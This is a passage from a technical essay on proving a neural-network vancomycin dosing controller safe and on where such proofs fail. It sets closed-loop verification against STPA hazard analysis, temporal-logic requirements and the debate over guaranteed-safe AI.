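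$$C(D,t) = \frac{D\,k_a}{V_d\,(k_a - k_e)}\left(e^{-k_e t} - e^{-k_a t}\right)$$

to the concentration. This rises while the gut absorbs the drug, peaks, and then falls. Setting the slope to zero gives the time and height of the peak:

$$t^* = \frac{\ln(k_a/k_e)}{k_a - k_e}, \qquad C(D,t^*) = pD \quad \text{with} \quad p = \frac{e^{-k_e t^*}}{V_d}$$

The exponentials are awkward, but for a given patient $p$ is just a number, and doubling the dose doubles the peak.

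For doses $D_0, D_1, \dots, D_n$ given at intervals of $\tau$, the total is

$$C_\Sigma(t) = \sum_{i=0}^{n} \max\bigl(0,\ C(D_i,\ t - i\tau)\bigr)$$

The maximum with zero removes doses that the patient has not yet received, for which the formula would give negative values. In Sirman and colleagues' model, the body eliminates the drug at a rate proportional to its concentration, so the contributions of the doses add up and the sum is exact. They call the sum an over-estimate, reasoning that the body eliminates the drug faster when there is more of it, but it contains no safety margin.

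### The condition on each dose and the proof by induction

If the present level is $c$, a dose is acceptable when the present level plus the new dose's peak stays within the limit:

$$c + p\,u(c) \le C_{\text{safe}} \quad \text{for every } c \text{ from } 0 \text{ to } C_{\text{safe}}$$

This condition is the $\psi$ of the dosing loop. By the safety theorem, if the network meets it, the starting level is within the limit, and the interval $\tau$ is at least $t^*$, then $C_\Sigma(t)$ never exceeds the limit, no matter how many doses are given.

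The proof is by induction over doses. The condition keeps the sum of the starting level and the first dose's peak below the limit, so the first dose alone also peaks below it. Suppose the total has stayed within the limit up to the moment of some later dose, and call the level at that moment $c'$. The interval between doses is long enough that the earlier doses have all passed their peaks, so from then on they contribute at most $c'$ in total. The new dose adds at most $p\,u(c')$. By the condition, the combined level stays within the limit until the next dose, when the same argument applies.

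Daggitt and colleagues, who use the same device as a case study, give example values without units: $k_a = 4.5$, $k_e = 3.5$, $V_d = 10$, a limit of 30 and a dosing interval of 2. With these values, a dose peaks after 0.25 time units, and $p$ is about 0.0415. The largest permitted dose with no drug in the blood is about 723. Each dose falls to less than 1% of its peak before the next is due, so this example hardly tests the accumulation that makes vancomycin dangerous. The induction works for any positive $k_a$ and $k_e$ that are not equal.

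The condition is cautious because it adds the new peak to a level that will have fallen by the time the peak arrives. With the example values and a level of 20, it allows a new dose to peak at no more than 10, but the total would reach only about 21, well below 30. A controller that follows this rule may therefore give less drug than it safely could, which matters if the infection persists.

### The split between Marabou and Rocq

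Once the patient's constants are known, the dose condition is linear in the network's input and output, so Marabou can check it. The researchers use Rocq, a proof assistant, to reason about the exponentials, the peaks and the unlimited number of doses. The case study takes about 1,200 lines of Rocq. They write the condition once in a language called Vehicle, which translates it into queries for Marabou and statements that the Rocq proof can use.

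Marabou checked a network with 192 hidden neurons over all permitted inputs, which are concentrations from zero to the limit and the ranges of temperature, white cell count, age and weight in section 1. It has to repeat the check for each new set of patient constants, although mathematically a successful check also covers any patient with a lower $p$, provided the interval is still long enough.

The white cell range starts at 7,500 per microlitre, but a healthy count is often lower, so a patient who recovers can leave the range that the proof covers. The dosing software could handle this by passing on 7,500 whenever the count is lower, since the count does not appear in the drug equation. The Rocq theorem also treats temperature and white cell count as fixed throughout treatment. This is easy to fix, because Marabou's result holds for every value in the range and the induction needs only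 an acceptable dose at each step.

When the level is exactly at the limit, the only acceptable dose is zero, but the exported network always outputs slightly more than zero. Sirman and colleagues therefore check two ranges separately. Up to 99% of the limit, the network must meet the dose condition. Above that, its output must be below a threshold, 0.001 in the example, and they count it as zero. A dose that small would raise the level by only about 0.00004, but the proof strictly applies only if the software withholds it.

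Rocq accepts Marabou's result as an axiom without checking it, so a bug in Marabou or in Vehicle's translation could invalidate the conclusion. Sirman and colleagues list this as a limitation. Desmartin, Isac and colleagues have built a checker for Marabou's proofs that would reduce the risk, but the dosing proof does not yet use it.

Sirman and colleagues also warn that a proof like theirs takes a lot of time, and that some systems have no linear condition strong enough to imply safety. They expect the method to work for any oral drug, because only the constants change. It would not carry over directly to a continuous infusion, which has no separate doses that peak and fade. *Impact of model-informed precision dosing in adults receiving vancomycin via continuous infusion* (Deschepper, 2026) reports a hospital trial of this form of treatment.

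### A sign error in the text

Since $p$ contains exponentials that a computer cannot store exactly, Vehicle uses upper and lower bounds for them. The proof is valid only if the bounds never underestimate the peak, and which bounds to use depends on whether $k_a$ or $k_e$ is larger.

The body of the *Vancomycert* paper reverses these cases. It gives both the fraction in the drug equation and the difference of exponentials as negative when $k_e$ is smaller than $k_a$, but both are positive in that case. With the example values, a check written that way would put the peak about 0.1% too low, so a network could pass and still slightly exceed the limit. The full specification in the paper's appendix and the Rocq code that Daggitt and colleagues print both have the cases right, so the mistake in the explanation does not affect the proof.

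Another mistake in Daggitt and colleagues' paper would matter more if someone copied it. The command in the text sets $k_a$ to 3.5 and $k_e$ to 4.5, but the generated code has these values reversed. With the constants swapped, a network could pass the check and still give doses that peak at 38.6, above the limit of 30.

### Drug already in the blood

The more serious problem is in the theorem itself, whose total $C_\Sigma$ adds up only the doses that the controller gave. The starting level $c$ determines the size of the first dose and is not used again. Daggitt and colleagues define the total in the same way.

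For example, the patient from section 1 needs 24 hours to clear half the drug, with a limit of 2 units and doses that act at once. If treatment starts at a level of 1.5 and the controller always gives the largest acceptable dose, it first gives 0.5, which brings the patient to 2. Twelve hours later the true level is 1.41, but $C_\Sigma$ includes only what is left of the first dose, or 0.35. The modelled controller therefore gives 1.65. The theorem's total is then exactly 2, which is within the limit, but the patient's true level would be 3.06.

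A real controller's blood test would measure 1.41, so the controller would give 0.59 instead. The theorem describes a different loop, in which the blood test detects only drug that the controller has given. It therefore bounds the actual concentration only for patients who start with no vancomycin in their blood, even though its wording allows any starting level up to the limit.

The repair looks straightforward. The total needs an extra term for the drug present at the start. The induction then works with the same condition on the network, because that condition already covers all the drug in the blood, so Marabou's check would not have to change. The new theorem would also have to assume that the starting level is no longer rising when the controller takes over. If a nurse has just given a dose by hand, the hospital would have to wait for that dose to peak before switching the controller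 on.

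## What a proof assumes and what a hazard analysis asks

Even with the missing term restored, the dosing theorem would be a result about equations. It protects a patient only if the body, the equipment and the staff behave as the proof requires. A closed-loop proof has six premises of this kind, and for each one an analyst can write a loss scenario in which it is false:

| Premise of the proof | Loss scenario that breaks it |
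|---|---|
| The safety property captures the harm | An elderly patient has an infection but no fever, and the network orders no dose (UCA-1) |
| The plant model covers the real patient | The kidneys fail, and the clinician leaves the controller in charge (UCA-6) |
| The sensors report the true state | A laboratory backlog leaves the controller with a blood level from before the last dose (UCA-2) |
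| The patient receives each dose as ordered | The nurse gives a dose so late that the next one is nearly due (UCA-4) |
| The installed network is the one that passed the check | A technician replaces a settings file without repeating the check |
| The solver is sound | A bug makes the verifier miss an unsafe dose, and the developers release the network |

The scenarios with UCA numbers come from section 2. The other two don't appear there because the control structure in that section includes nothing beyond the ward. If the analysts add the developers as a controller whose command is to release a version of the software, they have to ask when a release is unsafe, which leads them to both scenarios.

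### A harm that the property leaves out

As section 1 noted, a controller that withholds treatment satisfies the dosing loop's safety property. Sirman and colleagues start from a formal definition of safe dosing that requires only that some list of doses keeps the concentration within the limit, and a list of zeros does that. Their main theorem is stronger because it covers every network that meets the dose condition from section 5, but a useless network can meet that condition too.

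Suppose a network orders 0.0005 mg for every patient. This dose is above zero, as the specification requires, and small enough to pass both range checks described in section 5. Since the proof treats any dose below 0.001 as zero, the patients receive no vancomycin.

Engineers could add a second property, that the concentration never falls too low while the infection persists. The worst case for the proof would then be a patient who clears the drug fast and risks undertreatment, rather than one who clears it slowly and risks an overdose. They would also need a precise definition of when an infection has ended. Sirman and colleagues have equations for how temperature and white cell count respond to the drug, but used them only to generate training data.

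### Kidneys that fail

Consider a patient with an absorption rate of 1 per hour, an elimination rate of 0.1 per hour and a volume of 50 litres. These numbers are illustrative. The safe limit is 20 mg/L and the present level is 12 mg/L, so a new dose may add at most 8. By the formula in section 5, the dose peaks after $t^*$ hours, and each milligram then adds $p$ to the concentration:

$$t^* = \frac{\ln(1/0.1)}{1 - 0.1} = 2.56, \qquad p = \frac{e^{-0.1 \times 2.56}}{50} = 0.015485$$

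The largest permitted dose is 8/0.015485, or about 517 mg. Suppose the patient's kidneys are failing and the elimination rate has dropped to 0.02 per hour. The network has no input for kidney function, so it outputs the same dose for the same blood level, temperature and white cell count.

| | Elimination 0.1 per hour | Elimination 0.02 per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Time until the dose peaks | 2.6 hours | 4.0 hours |
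| Rise from 517 mg at its peak | 8.0 mg/L | 9.5 mg/L |
| Highest level by the proof's formula | 20.0 mg/L | 21.5 mg/L |
| Highest level, allowing for clearance of the first 12 mg/L | 17.7 mg/L | 20.7 mg/L |

The theorem is still true even though the patient is over the limit. It holds for patients with an elimination rate of 0.1, the value the developers entered when they ran the check, and this patient's rate is no longer 0.1.

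The proof's formula somewhat overstates the drug level, as section 5 explained. Allowing for clearance, the patient peaks at 20.7 mg/L and stays above the limit for about four hours. The overstatement gives some protection, since for this dose the elimination rate could fall to about a third of its assumed value before the patient exceeded the limit. It gives no protection to a patient who starts with no drug in the blood. That patient's largest permitted first dose, about 1,292 mg, would produce a peak of 23.8 mg/L.

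Once someone has written the kidney scenario down, engineers can change the model to cover it. If the kidneys stopped working altogether, the whole dose would stay in the body and could raise the concentration by at most the dose divided by 50 litres. A dose of 400 mg would therefore keep this patient within the limit at any elimination rate. In patients with healthy kidneys, though, the level just before each dose would settle at about 6.5 mg/L instead of 7.6 if the controller always gave the largest dose it could. That would increase the risk of the other hazard, an untreated infection.

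### Readings that are wrong

The dosing proof assumes that every blood level reading is exact. Engineers can relax this assumption if they know how large the error in a reading can be. For example, if laboratory errors never exceed 1.5 mg/L, engineers can treat every reading as 1.5 mg/L too low. At a reading of 12 mg/L, the largest permitted dose then falls from 517 mg to 420 mg.

An old result can cause a much larger error. A reading from before the last dose might be 8 mg/L too low, and a controller that allowed for errors of that size would order no dose at a reading of 12 mg/L. It makes more sense to require the software to reject old results, as R-2 does in section 2.

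Lin, Pinto and Bansal (2025), in *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, brought estimation errors into a closed-loop proof. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability assigns each state a number, which is the closest the system will come to failure from there if the disturbances are as bad as possible and the controller responds as well as it can. A state is safe if its number is positive. The standard method assumes that the controller knows the true state. Lin and colleagues instead fixed the controller, so that only the disturbance $d$ and the estimation error $e$ could vary, and computed the worst combination of the two:

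$$\dot{x} = f(x,\ \pi(x + e),\ d)$$

Here $\pi$ is the controller, which receives the estimate $x + e$ instead of the true state $x$.

One of Lin and colleagues' test cases is an aircraft that taxis at 5 metres per second and must stay within 10 metres of the runway's centreline for 20 seconds. A neural network estimates its position and heading from a camera on the wing. Nobody can derive from first principles how wrong such a network might be, so they measured its errors on images from a flight simulator. They proved the aircraft safe for all errors up to a bound that covered 99.68% of the measured errors. With a bound that covered 99.7%, the worst-case errors would take the aircraft off the runway, although the researchers found other steering settings that remained safe at that level.

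If the camera took one image a second and errors were independent, about 6% of 20-second runs would include an error beyond the proven bound. Far fewer than 6% would end in an accident, because the proof allows for every error being in the worst direction at once, and a single larger error may do no harm. But real errors are often not independent. For example, low sun can spoil every image for a minute. The proof now assumes that sensor errors stay within a measured bound, rather than that the sensors are exact. This assumption is more believable, but it depends on how well the simulator's images represent a real runway.

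Perception is also hard to verify because engineers usually can't write down what a correct output would be. A verifier would need a formula for which arrays of pixels show a pedestrian, and no such formula exists. Lin and colleagues could avoid this problem because a simulator records the aircraft's true position, so a correct output is one close to a known number. The emergency-braking study in section 4 avoided it by replacing the camera with a network that generates images. Both proofs depend on sample images for their connection to the real world.

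### Doses that come late

Suppose the patient has healthy kidneys and no vancomycin in the blood, and is due a first dose of 1,292 mg. An emergency keeps the nurse away, and she gives the dose eleven and a half hours late. When the next dose falls due half an hour later, an accurate blood test shows 9.9 mg/L, because the body has not yet absorbed most of the drug. The network may order another 653 mg based on that reading, and the concentration then climbs to about 30 mg/L.

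The theorem requires doses to be at least as far apart as the time a dose takes to peak, which is 2.6 hours for this patient. The delay made the interval shorter than that, although the sensors and the drug equation were correct. A mathematician might not examine this condition further, because a 12-hour schedule seems to satisfy it easily, but an analyst who goes through the nurse's commands has to ask what happens if each one comes late.

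### Software that differs from the verified version

Software rescales each input before it reaches the dosing network, subtracting an average and dividing by the input's typical spread. Sirman and colleagues' specification reads these averages and spreads from files, so the result of the check applies to the network together with those files.

Suppose the average blood level in the file was 10 mg/L during the check, and a technician later installs a file in which it is 14, without changing the network. The network then receives a true level of 12 as the input that used to represent 8. It may order up to 775 mg, which would be safe at 8. By the proof's formula, a 775 mg dose would raise the patient's level from 12 to 24 mg/L.

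For ordinary software, proofs about the installed version have become much more practical. Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol* describes a project in which AI agents wrote 5.3 million lines of proof about the compiled encryption code of the messaging app Signal. The proof shows that the code's instructions do what the specification requires. The team checked the compiled program instead of the source code, so a faulty compiler could not introduce an error after the proof. According to UA.News' *Google DeepMind formally verifies part of Signal protocol*, the project took four weeks and covered parts of the protocol, not the whole app. The proof correctly failed when the researchers tried older versions with known faults.

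Spyware that reads Signal messages from the screen doesn't have to break the encryption, so Tom's Hardware goes too far in concluding that Signal is safe. A comparable proof for the dosing software could rule out the wrong settings file but would not help the patient with failing kidneys.

### Time steps, rounding and solver bugs

A proof can also fail to carry over because of numerical approximations in the tools. *Closing the Loop* builds its discrete-time plant models with the forward Euler method, which assumes that the rate of change at the start of each step stays constant until the end of the step. With an elimination rate of 0.1 per hour and one-hour steps, the model removes 10% of the remaining drug every hour. After 12 hours, 28.2% is left, whereas the exact equation leaves 30.1%. For a patient who starts at 20 mg/L, the model gives 5.6 mg/L instead of 6.0. The error is small, but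 it is in the dangerous direction because it makes the drug seem to disappear faster than it does.

A step-by-step model can also miss what happens between steps. A dose of 2,583 mg would raise this patient's drug level from zero to a peak of 40 mg/L, but the level would fall to 17.3 mg/L by the time the next dose was due. A proof that checked only the dosing times would find no violation. The vancomycin theorem avoids both problems because it uses the exact solution of the drug equation and covers every moment.

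Rounding is harder to avoid. Computers store most numbers to a limited precision, so the network on a ward computes a slightly different function from the one defined mathematically. *Formal Verification is Overrated* (Hatfield-Dodds, 2024) argues that, for models with billions of parameters, a proof that treats these rounded numbers as exact is irrelevant to the real system.

The objection looks overstated for the dosing network. The network performs about 9,000 multiplications, each with a relative error of at most 6 in 100 million at ordinary precision. If all those errors were in the same direction, a 517 mg dose would change by roughly 0.3 mg, and the concentration by 0.004 mg/L. The developers could allow for this error by proving the property for a limit of 19.9 instead of 20. They would still have to check whether large numbers inside the network nearly cancel each other, because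 the estimate would then be too low.

Bugs in the tools have no such natural bound. As section 5 described, a bug in Marabou or in Vehicle's translation could invalidate the dosing proof. The proof also depends on numbers that people pass between tools, such as the bounds on the exponentials in the dosing condition, which a separate program calculates and someone enters into Vehicle on the command line. Vehicle does not check these bounds, so the proof assistant has to. For solvers other than Marabou, Sirman and colleagues point to existing systems that check each result independently, including SMTCoq, which replays a solver's result inside Rocq.

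### What a list of scenarios cannot rule out

Any competent STPA of the ward would include the entry "the controller orders a dose that takes the concentration above the limit" and a constraint forbidding this. The analysts would still not know whether a particular network obeys the constraint at every concentration between zero and the limit.

Suppose a network orders a safe dose of 400 mg at levels around 12 mg/L. Three extra neurons are enough to add a narrow spike, so that the dose rises from 400 mg at 12.3 mg/L to 800 mg at 12.4 and returns to 400 mg by 12.5. A patient at 12.4 would reach 24.8 mg/L. Testers who tried every whole number from 0 to 20 would miss the spike. A verifier such as Marabou would find the spike because it searches the whole range.

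Random testing can miss unsafe states even when it looks thorough. Lin and colleagues also studied a planetary rover that drives in the dark, where its position estimate gets worse by up to 0.1 metres per second. For each starting state on a grid, they simulated 10,000 runs with random errors. The results barely changed after the first tenth of the runs, which would normally suggest little was left to find. But the exact calculation revealed many unsafe states that the simulations had missed, because those failures happen only when the errors keep going in one direction, and random errors rarely do.

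The collision-avoidance networks in section 5 are a similar case. Aviation engineers knew that reversing a climb instruction at the last moment could cause a collision, but it took a verifier to find the thousands of regions in which the networks did this.

### The dispute over guarantees for AI

Leveson's reservations about proof go back to accidents like the loss of the Mars Polar Lander. In *Engineering a Safer World*, she argues that highly reliable software is not necessarily safe. A proof that the lander's software met its requirements would have succeeded, but the lander would still have been lost.

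This objection applies to proofs about one component. A closed-loop proof of the whole landing would have failed and exposed the error if its plant model had included the signals that the legs send as they unfold. But the person writing that model would have had to know about the signals. The engineers who wrote the software's requirements also needed to account for them, and they got the requirements wrong.

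*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) makes the most ambitious case for proof. It proposes that an AI system come with a quantitative guarantee built from a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. In the dosing loop, these would be the drug equations, the concentration limit, and Marabou together with Rocq. The guarantee may be a proof or an upper bound on the probability of breaking the specification. The world model can be incomplete, but it should include every future effect that matters to the specification and overestimate those effects where possible. The 400 mg dose that allows for total kidney failure is one such overestimate.

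Hatfield-Dodds replies that this doesn't solve the problem ("you've just moved it around a bit"), because someone still has to show that the world model matches the world. He would rather spend the time asking directly what could go wrong and why. This is called threat modelling, and it has much in common with hazard analysis. His main example is a proposal that DNA synthesis machines should prove each sequence harmless to humans before making it. He thinks the model needed for such a proof is far beyond present science, because biologists don't know what much of the human body's own RNA does.

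The objection is good, but it applies to hazard analysis too. A control structure that omits the pharmacist is also a bad model of the ward, and a threat model can have the same kind of gap. A doctor can at least compare the elimination rate that the dosing proof depends on, 0.1 per hour, with a patient's measured clearance, whereas it is harder to check whether somebody is missing from a diagram.

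Some proponents also reply that engineers should design systems so that proofs about them are possible, instead of trying to verify whatever system a company builds. The physicist Max Tegmark gives a small example in the talk *Provably Safe AI*. A program analyzes a network that has learned to add numbers and writes ordinary code that does the same job. A verifier then proves that the code adds any numbers correctly, including ones outside the training data. Tegmark argues that it should be illegal to build artificial general intelligence without at least quantitative safety bounds, just as it is illegal to sell a drug without them.

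Addition is an unusually favourable case because everyone agrees what the right answer is, while there is no comparable definition of when an infection needs more vancomycin. Hatfield-Dodds supports using AI to write verified software, but he doubts that explicit code will match machine learning at the tasks it does best. If he is right, companies will keep using networks for those tasks, and the risks from those networks will remain.

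The largest attempt to put the 2024 proposal into practice has since changed direction. David Dalrymple, the paper's first author, directed the £59 million Safeguarded AI programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). In April 2025, the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) announced that nine teams would work on quantitative guarantees for sectors such as infrastructure, healthcare and manufacturing. One Oxford team was to study AI that coordinates electric cars, heat pumps and home batteries on the power grid. Its members hoped guarantees would persuade grid operators to adopt this technique, which the operators had so far avoided.

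Another part of the programme was to develop a general-purpose method for building AI with such guarantees. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page lists that part as cancelled, in "a strategic pivot". In an interview with ARIA (2025) that November, the programme's director said that the mathematical tools would no longer be aimed narrowly at controlling physical systems but would also serve software and hardware verification, among other uses. In a later update to the *Safeguarded AI* page, ARIA says it expects the first applications to be in cybersecurity and microelectronics.

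In these fields, people designed the thing they need to model. A processor's manual specifies what each instruction does, but no such specification exists for a kidney. ARIA does not give this as its reason, so the change of direction is only weak evidence that the critics were right about physical systems. But ARIA's revised plan, *Safeguarded AI programme thesis v2*, does treat which systems and behaviours anyone can model formally as an open research question. In January 2026, Storyboard18's *World running out of time for AI safety* reported Dalrymple's view that a complete guarantee of reliability may not arrive in time, and that the realistic course is to control and mitigate the harm.

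## Turning unsafe control actions into requirements that can be checked

The hazard analysis in section 2 produced requirements that nobody has proved. R-2, for example, requires the dosing software to reject a blood level measured before the previous dose. Someone has to rewrite R-2 as a formula before a program can check it. Rewriting a requirement this way can expose gaps in it, but can also change its meaning.

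### The four parts of an unsafe control action

In his chapter of *An STPA Primer*, Thomas splits every unsafe control action into four parts:

| | Controller | Type | Command | Context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCA-1 | The dosing controller | withholds | a dose | when the concentration is too low to work and the infection persists |
| UCA-2 | The dosing controller | gives | an order for a full dose | when the latest blood level dates from before the previous dose |

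Analysts can copy the controller and the command from the control structure, and there are only a few types. The context takes more work, because they have to express it as values of variables in the controller's process model. Thomas's example is a controller that opens train doors. Opening them is dangerous if the train is moving. It is also dangerous if the train has stopped away from a platform, except in an emergency, when the passengers have to get out. The dangerous context is therefore

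$$\text{moving} \;\vee\; (\neg\,\text{at platform} \wedge \neg\,\text{emergency})$$

where ∨ means "or", ∧ means "and" and ¬ means "not".

UCA-2 applies when the blood level is not fresh, so the analysts have to define "fresh". As UCA-2 is worded, a sample that the nurse took half an hour after a late dose would count as fresh. Section 6 showed how such a sample can lead to an overdose, because most of the drug has not reached the blood yet. In that example the blood level peaks 2.6 hours after a dose, so a better definition is that the nurse took the sample at least 2.6 hours after the last dose the patient actually received. From then on the level can only fall until the next dose, so an old reading may be higher than the current level but not lower.

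### Two dosing rules in temporal logic

Linear temporal logic (LTL) describes what happens over a sequence of steps. $G\,p$ means that $p$ is true at every step from now on, $F\,p$ that it is true now or at some later step, and $X\,p$ that it is true at the next step. UCA-2 and the concentration limit together give an overdose rule:

$$G\bigl(\text{dose} \rightarrow (\text{fresh} \wedge c + pD \le C_{\text{safe}})\bigr)$$

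Here $c$ is the latest blood level, $D$ is the dose and $p$ is the rise in concentration per milligram, as in section 5. The controller may order a dose only if the measurement is fresh and the predicted peak is within the limit.

UCA-1 gives a missed-dose rule. If the level is low and a dose is due, a dose or an alarm must follow within an hour:

$$G\bigl((\text{low} \wedge \text{due}) \rightarrow F_{\le 12}(\text{dose} \vee \text{alarm})\bigr)$$

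With steps of five minutes, $F_{\le 12}$ means "now or within the next 12 steps". Basic LTL can't state a time limit directly, so this is shorthand for a longer formula built from $X$. "Due" means that the schedule calls for a dose and the infection persists. "Dose" must mean a dose large enough to work. Otherwise the useless network from section 6, which orders 0.0005 mg for everyone, would satisfy the rule.

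The alarm has the same role as R-3 in section 2. It lets the software satisfy both rules when it has only an old result and is not allowed to order a dose.

Different parts of the loop have to satisfy different parts of these rules:

| Condition | What it depends on | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| The predicted peak is within the limit at every permitted input | The network | A network verifier such as Marabou |
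| No order goes out on a reading that is not fresh | The surrounding software | Model checking or a proof about the program |
| An alarm sounds within an hour if there is no dose | The surrounding software | Model checking, with a clock in the model |
| The recorded sampling time is correct | The nurse | Observation and audits |
| Someone answers the alarm and treats the patient | The clinician and the nurse | Drills and ward records |

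The network never receives a sampling time, so no check on the network alone could cover freshness.

The software's part is small enough for model checking, in which a program visits every state a finite model can reach. Four yes-or-no variables (fresh, low, due and alarm) and a count from 0 to 12 give at most 208 states. If a programmer restarts the count whenever the laboratory sends a result, and the laboratory resends an old result every half hour, the alarm never sounds. Testers who tried a backlog with no results at all would see the alarm work, but a model checker would find the fault and list the events that lead to it.

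The deadline lets the hospital check its records for alarms that nobody answered in time, though no formula can make a clinician answer one. If the rule required a response only "eventually", no finite record could show a violation.

### From STPA to a model checker

Abdulkhaleq, Wagner and Leveson (2015), in *A comprehensive safety engineering approach for software-intensive systems based on STPA*, worked out a route from hazard analysis to model checking and demonstrated it on a car's adaptive cruise control:

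1. Analysts find the unsafe control actions and write a requirement in prose for each.
2. They refine the requirements with a context table, like the one in section 3.
3. Engineers translate each refined requirement into temporal logic.
4. They draw the controller's behaviour as a statechart, a diagram of its states and the conditions for moving between them.
5. They translate the statechart for the model checker NuSMV and run the check.
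6. They generate tests from the same statechart and run them on the actual software.

The context table for the command to accelerate had 72 combinations of values. Abdulkhaleq and his co-authors cut these to 12 by keeping just enough rows to include every pair of values, and then to 6 by removing rows in which the system would be off. The first cut seems risky in a worst-case method, because a hazard that needs three particular values at once might not appear in any of the 12 rows.

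The statechart satisfied every formula when checked with NuSMV. Abdulkhaleq and colleagues explain that this was because they had built the statechart from the same requirements as the formulas. The result therefore confirms that their translation was consistent, but it provides little evidence about a real car. Their method also lets engineers extract a model from the program's code and check it with another tool, SPIN, which would be a much harder test. They list the amount of manual work as a limitation.

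In *A Systematic and Semi-Automatic Safety-Based Test Case Generation Approach*, Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2016) automated several of these steps, including the translation into temporal logic and the generation of tests. They illustrated the approach with cruise control software for a Lego robot. Automation prevents copying errors, but a wrong translation rule will produce the same error in every requirement.

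### What changes when prose becomes formulas

One cruise control requirement is that the controller should not accelerate when it reaches a safe distance. Abdulkhaleq and colleagues' formula for it requires the controller to accelerate whenever the car is below the desired speed, the distance is greater than the safe distance, cruise mode is on and the brake is off. A controller that always accelerates, even directly behind another car, satisfies this formula. The formula better fits another of their requirements, that the car should speed up when the lane ahead is clear, so they may have mixed up the labels. A model checker cannot catch this kind of mistake because it uses only the formula, not the written requirement.

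Petzold and von Hanxleden (2024), in *From STPA to Safe Behavior Models*, found more general problems. If withholding a command is hazardous in some context, the requirement could be to give the command at every step while the context lasts, or to give it at least once. Abdulkhaleq's group had used $G(\text{context} \rightarrow \text{command})$, which requires the command at every step. For UCA-1 with five-minute steps, the controller would have to give a new dose every five minutes until the blood level rose. Since each dose takes hours to peak, software that followed the formula would cause an overdose. Petzold and von Hanxleden instead require the command at least once before the context ends. Their formula has no deadline, though, so a dose given a week late would satisfy it if the patient was still ill and the level still low.

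They also show that the group's formula for late commands rejects a controller that responds at once. No controller can satisfy the formula once the context arises, because one half requires an immediate command and the other half forbids it. Their replacement requires the command at the first step of the context.

Their own formula for early commands also has a gap, because it forbids the command only in the last step before the context begins. If a dose becomes safe once the previous one has peaked, the formula rules out an order five minutes too early but allows one an hour too early. Since specialists in logic make such mistakes, hospital engineers will too. It would be sensible to test each formula on a few invented runs and have someone from the ward say which ones should pass.

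Petzold and von Hanxleden then generate a controller's statechart automatically from the formulas. They extend STPA with "desired control actions", which specify what the controller should do, because a statechart built only from prohibitions could satisfy them by doing nothing.

Translation can also change what a word refers to. In an STPA, the context describes the patient's actual state, but when engineers check the formula on software, "low" refers to the latest stored reading. Suppose "low" means below 10 mg/L. A nurse takes a sample three hours after a dose, the laboratory reports 15 mg/L, and the next sample goes missing. When the next dose is due nine hours later, the patient's level has dropped to about 6.5 mg/L, but the stored reading is still 15 mg/L. The missed-dose rule then requires neither a dose nor an alarm, so the software can do neither and pass the check, leaving the patient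 untreated.

The reading of 15 even counts as fresh, because "fresh" is defined only to prevent overdose. To cover undertreatment, the rule should also require an alarm if a dose is due and the latest reading is more than TBD hours old.

### Controllers without rules to read

This procedure works best for a controller with named variables and written rules. The dosing network has no written rules or process model, as section 2 noted. Analysts can still write unsafe control actions for it, since these concern its outputs. The fourth step of STPA is harder because they have to explain why the network would give an unsafe command, and they can't look for a faulty rule to correct, as they could with written software.

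*STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Qi, Dong and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 31 papers that applied STPA to systems with learned parts. All but two covered only the system in operation, and none covered the trained model's internals. Qi and colleagues therefore proposed DeepSTPA, which adds the developers' work and the network's layers to the control structure. In their example of an emergency braking system, one unsafe control action is the developers writing an incomplete reward function (the score that the system learns to maximise). Another is a network layer discarding too much of the camera image.

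The entry about the layer describes a cause, not a command given in some context, so it would normally belong in the fourth step. Many of the resulting requirements are standard training advice, such as replaying past experience to the network, and following them would not show that the car brakes in time. Qi and colleagues rate DeepSTPA as comprehensive and ordinary STPA as partial, but they also rate DeepSTPA as slower and more difficult. These ratings are their own, and they do not report how many hazards each method found.

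*UniSTPA* (Kou, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) extends the analysis in a similar way for a car that drives itself on highways. It covers five stages, from gathering traffic scenarios to deployment, and 11 of its 14 example unsafe control actions occur before deployment. In one, the developers leave out scenarios with vehicles weaving at ramps. In another, they optimise the model for fast cruising at the expense of safe merging. Unlike the dosing network, the car's model has separate modules for perception, navigation and planning that analysts can examine.

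Kou and colleagues argue that an analysis of the car in operation would miss most of these problems. That is plausible, but analysts can also include the developers as a controller in ordinary STPA, as section 6 did. The main contribution of both extensions seems to be reminding analysts to do so. Neither produces a condition that a verifier could check on the trained network, and Kou and colleagues leave formal verification to future work.

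### Looking for loss scenarios by experiment

*RL-STPA* (Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues, 2026) uses experiments to find out when a learned controller gives unsafe commands. The controller is a neural network that flies a small simulated drone through a forest to deliver a package. It learned by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and adjusts itself to earn more reward. The drone must fly no faster than 15 metres per second, stay at least 0.25 metres from obstacles and deliver the package within 0.5 metres of its target.

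Since the network has no separate rules to analyse, Senczyszyn and colleagues divide the flight into three subtasks: take-off and navigation, obstacle avoidance, and descent and landing. They train the network on the whole flight but test it on each subtask separately, under disturbances chosen from fixed ranges:

| Disturbance | Range |
|---|---|
| Random noise in sensors and actuators | Standard deviation from 0 to 0.5 |
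| Blocked field of view | 0 to 50% |
| Sensor delay | 0 to 5 frames |
| Actuator delay | 0 to 5 time steps |
| Wind | 0 to 40 miles per hour (about 18 m/s) |
| Fog density | 0 to 1 |

The plan also includes moving obstacles. The published results cover only obstacle avoidance, with different winds and arrangements of trees:

| Condition | Success rate |
|---|---|
| No wind | 100% |
| Wind of 2.25 m/s | 100% |
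| Wind of 4.5 m/s | 95% |
| Wind of 9 m/s | 55% |
| Wind of 18 m/s | 40% |
| Cluster of three trees, no wind | 90% |

Senczyszyn and colleagues attribute the failures mainly to avoidance manoeuvres of the wrong strength. They conclude that the drone is safe to deploy in winds up to 4.5 m/s among obstacles that do not vary in size.

That conclusion conflicts with their own hazard analysis. In the easiest test, with a single tree and no wind, the drone got past the tree in all 20 runs but came closer to it than 0.25 metres, which their analysis lists as a hazard. The success rate of 95% is also a weak basis for calling a drone safe, and section 8 discusses how little 20 runs can establish.

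They changed the reward to penalise close passes and added training in stronger winds, but they do not report whether this helped. They acknowledge that the method "cannot provide formal guarantees" and that testing may miss rare cases.

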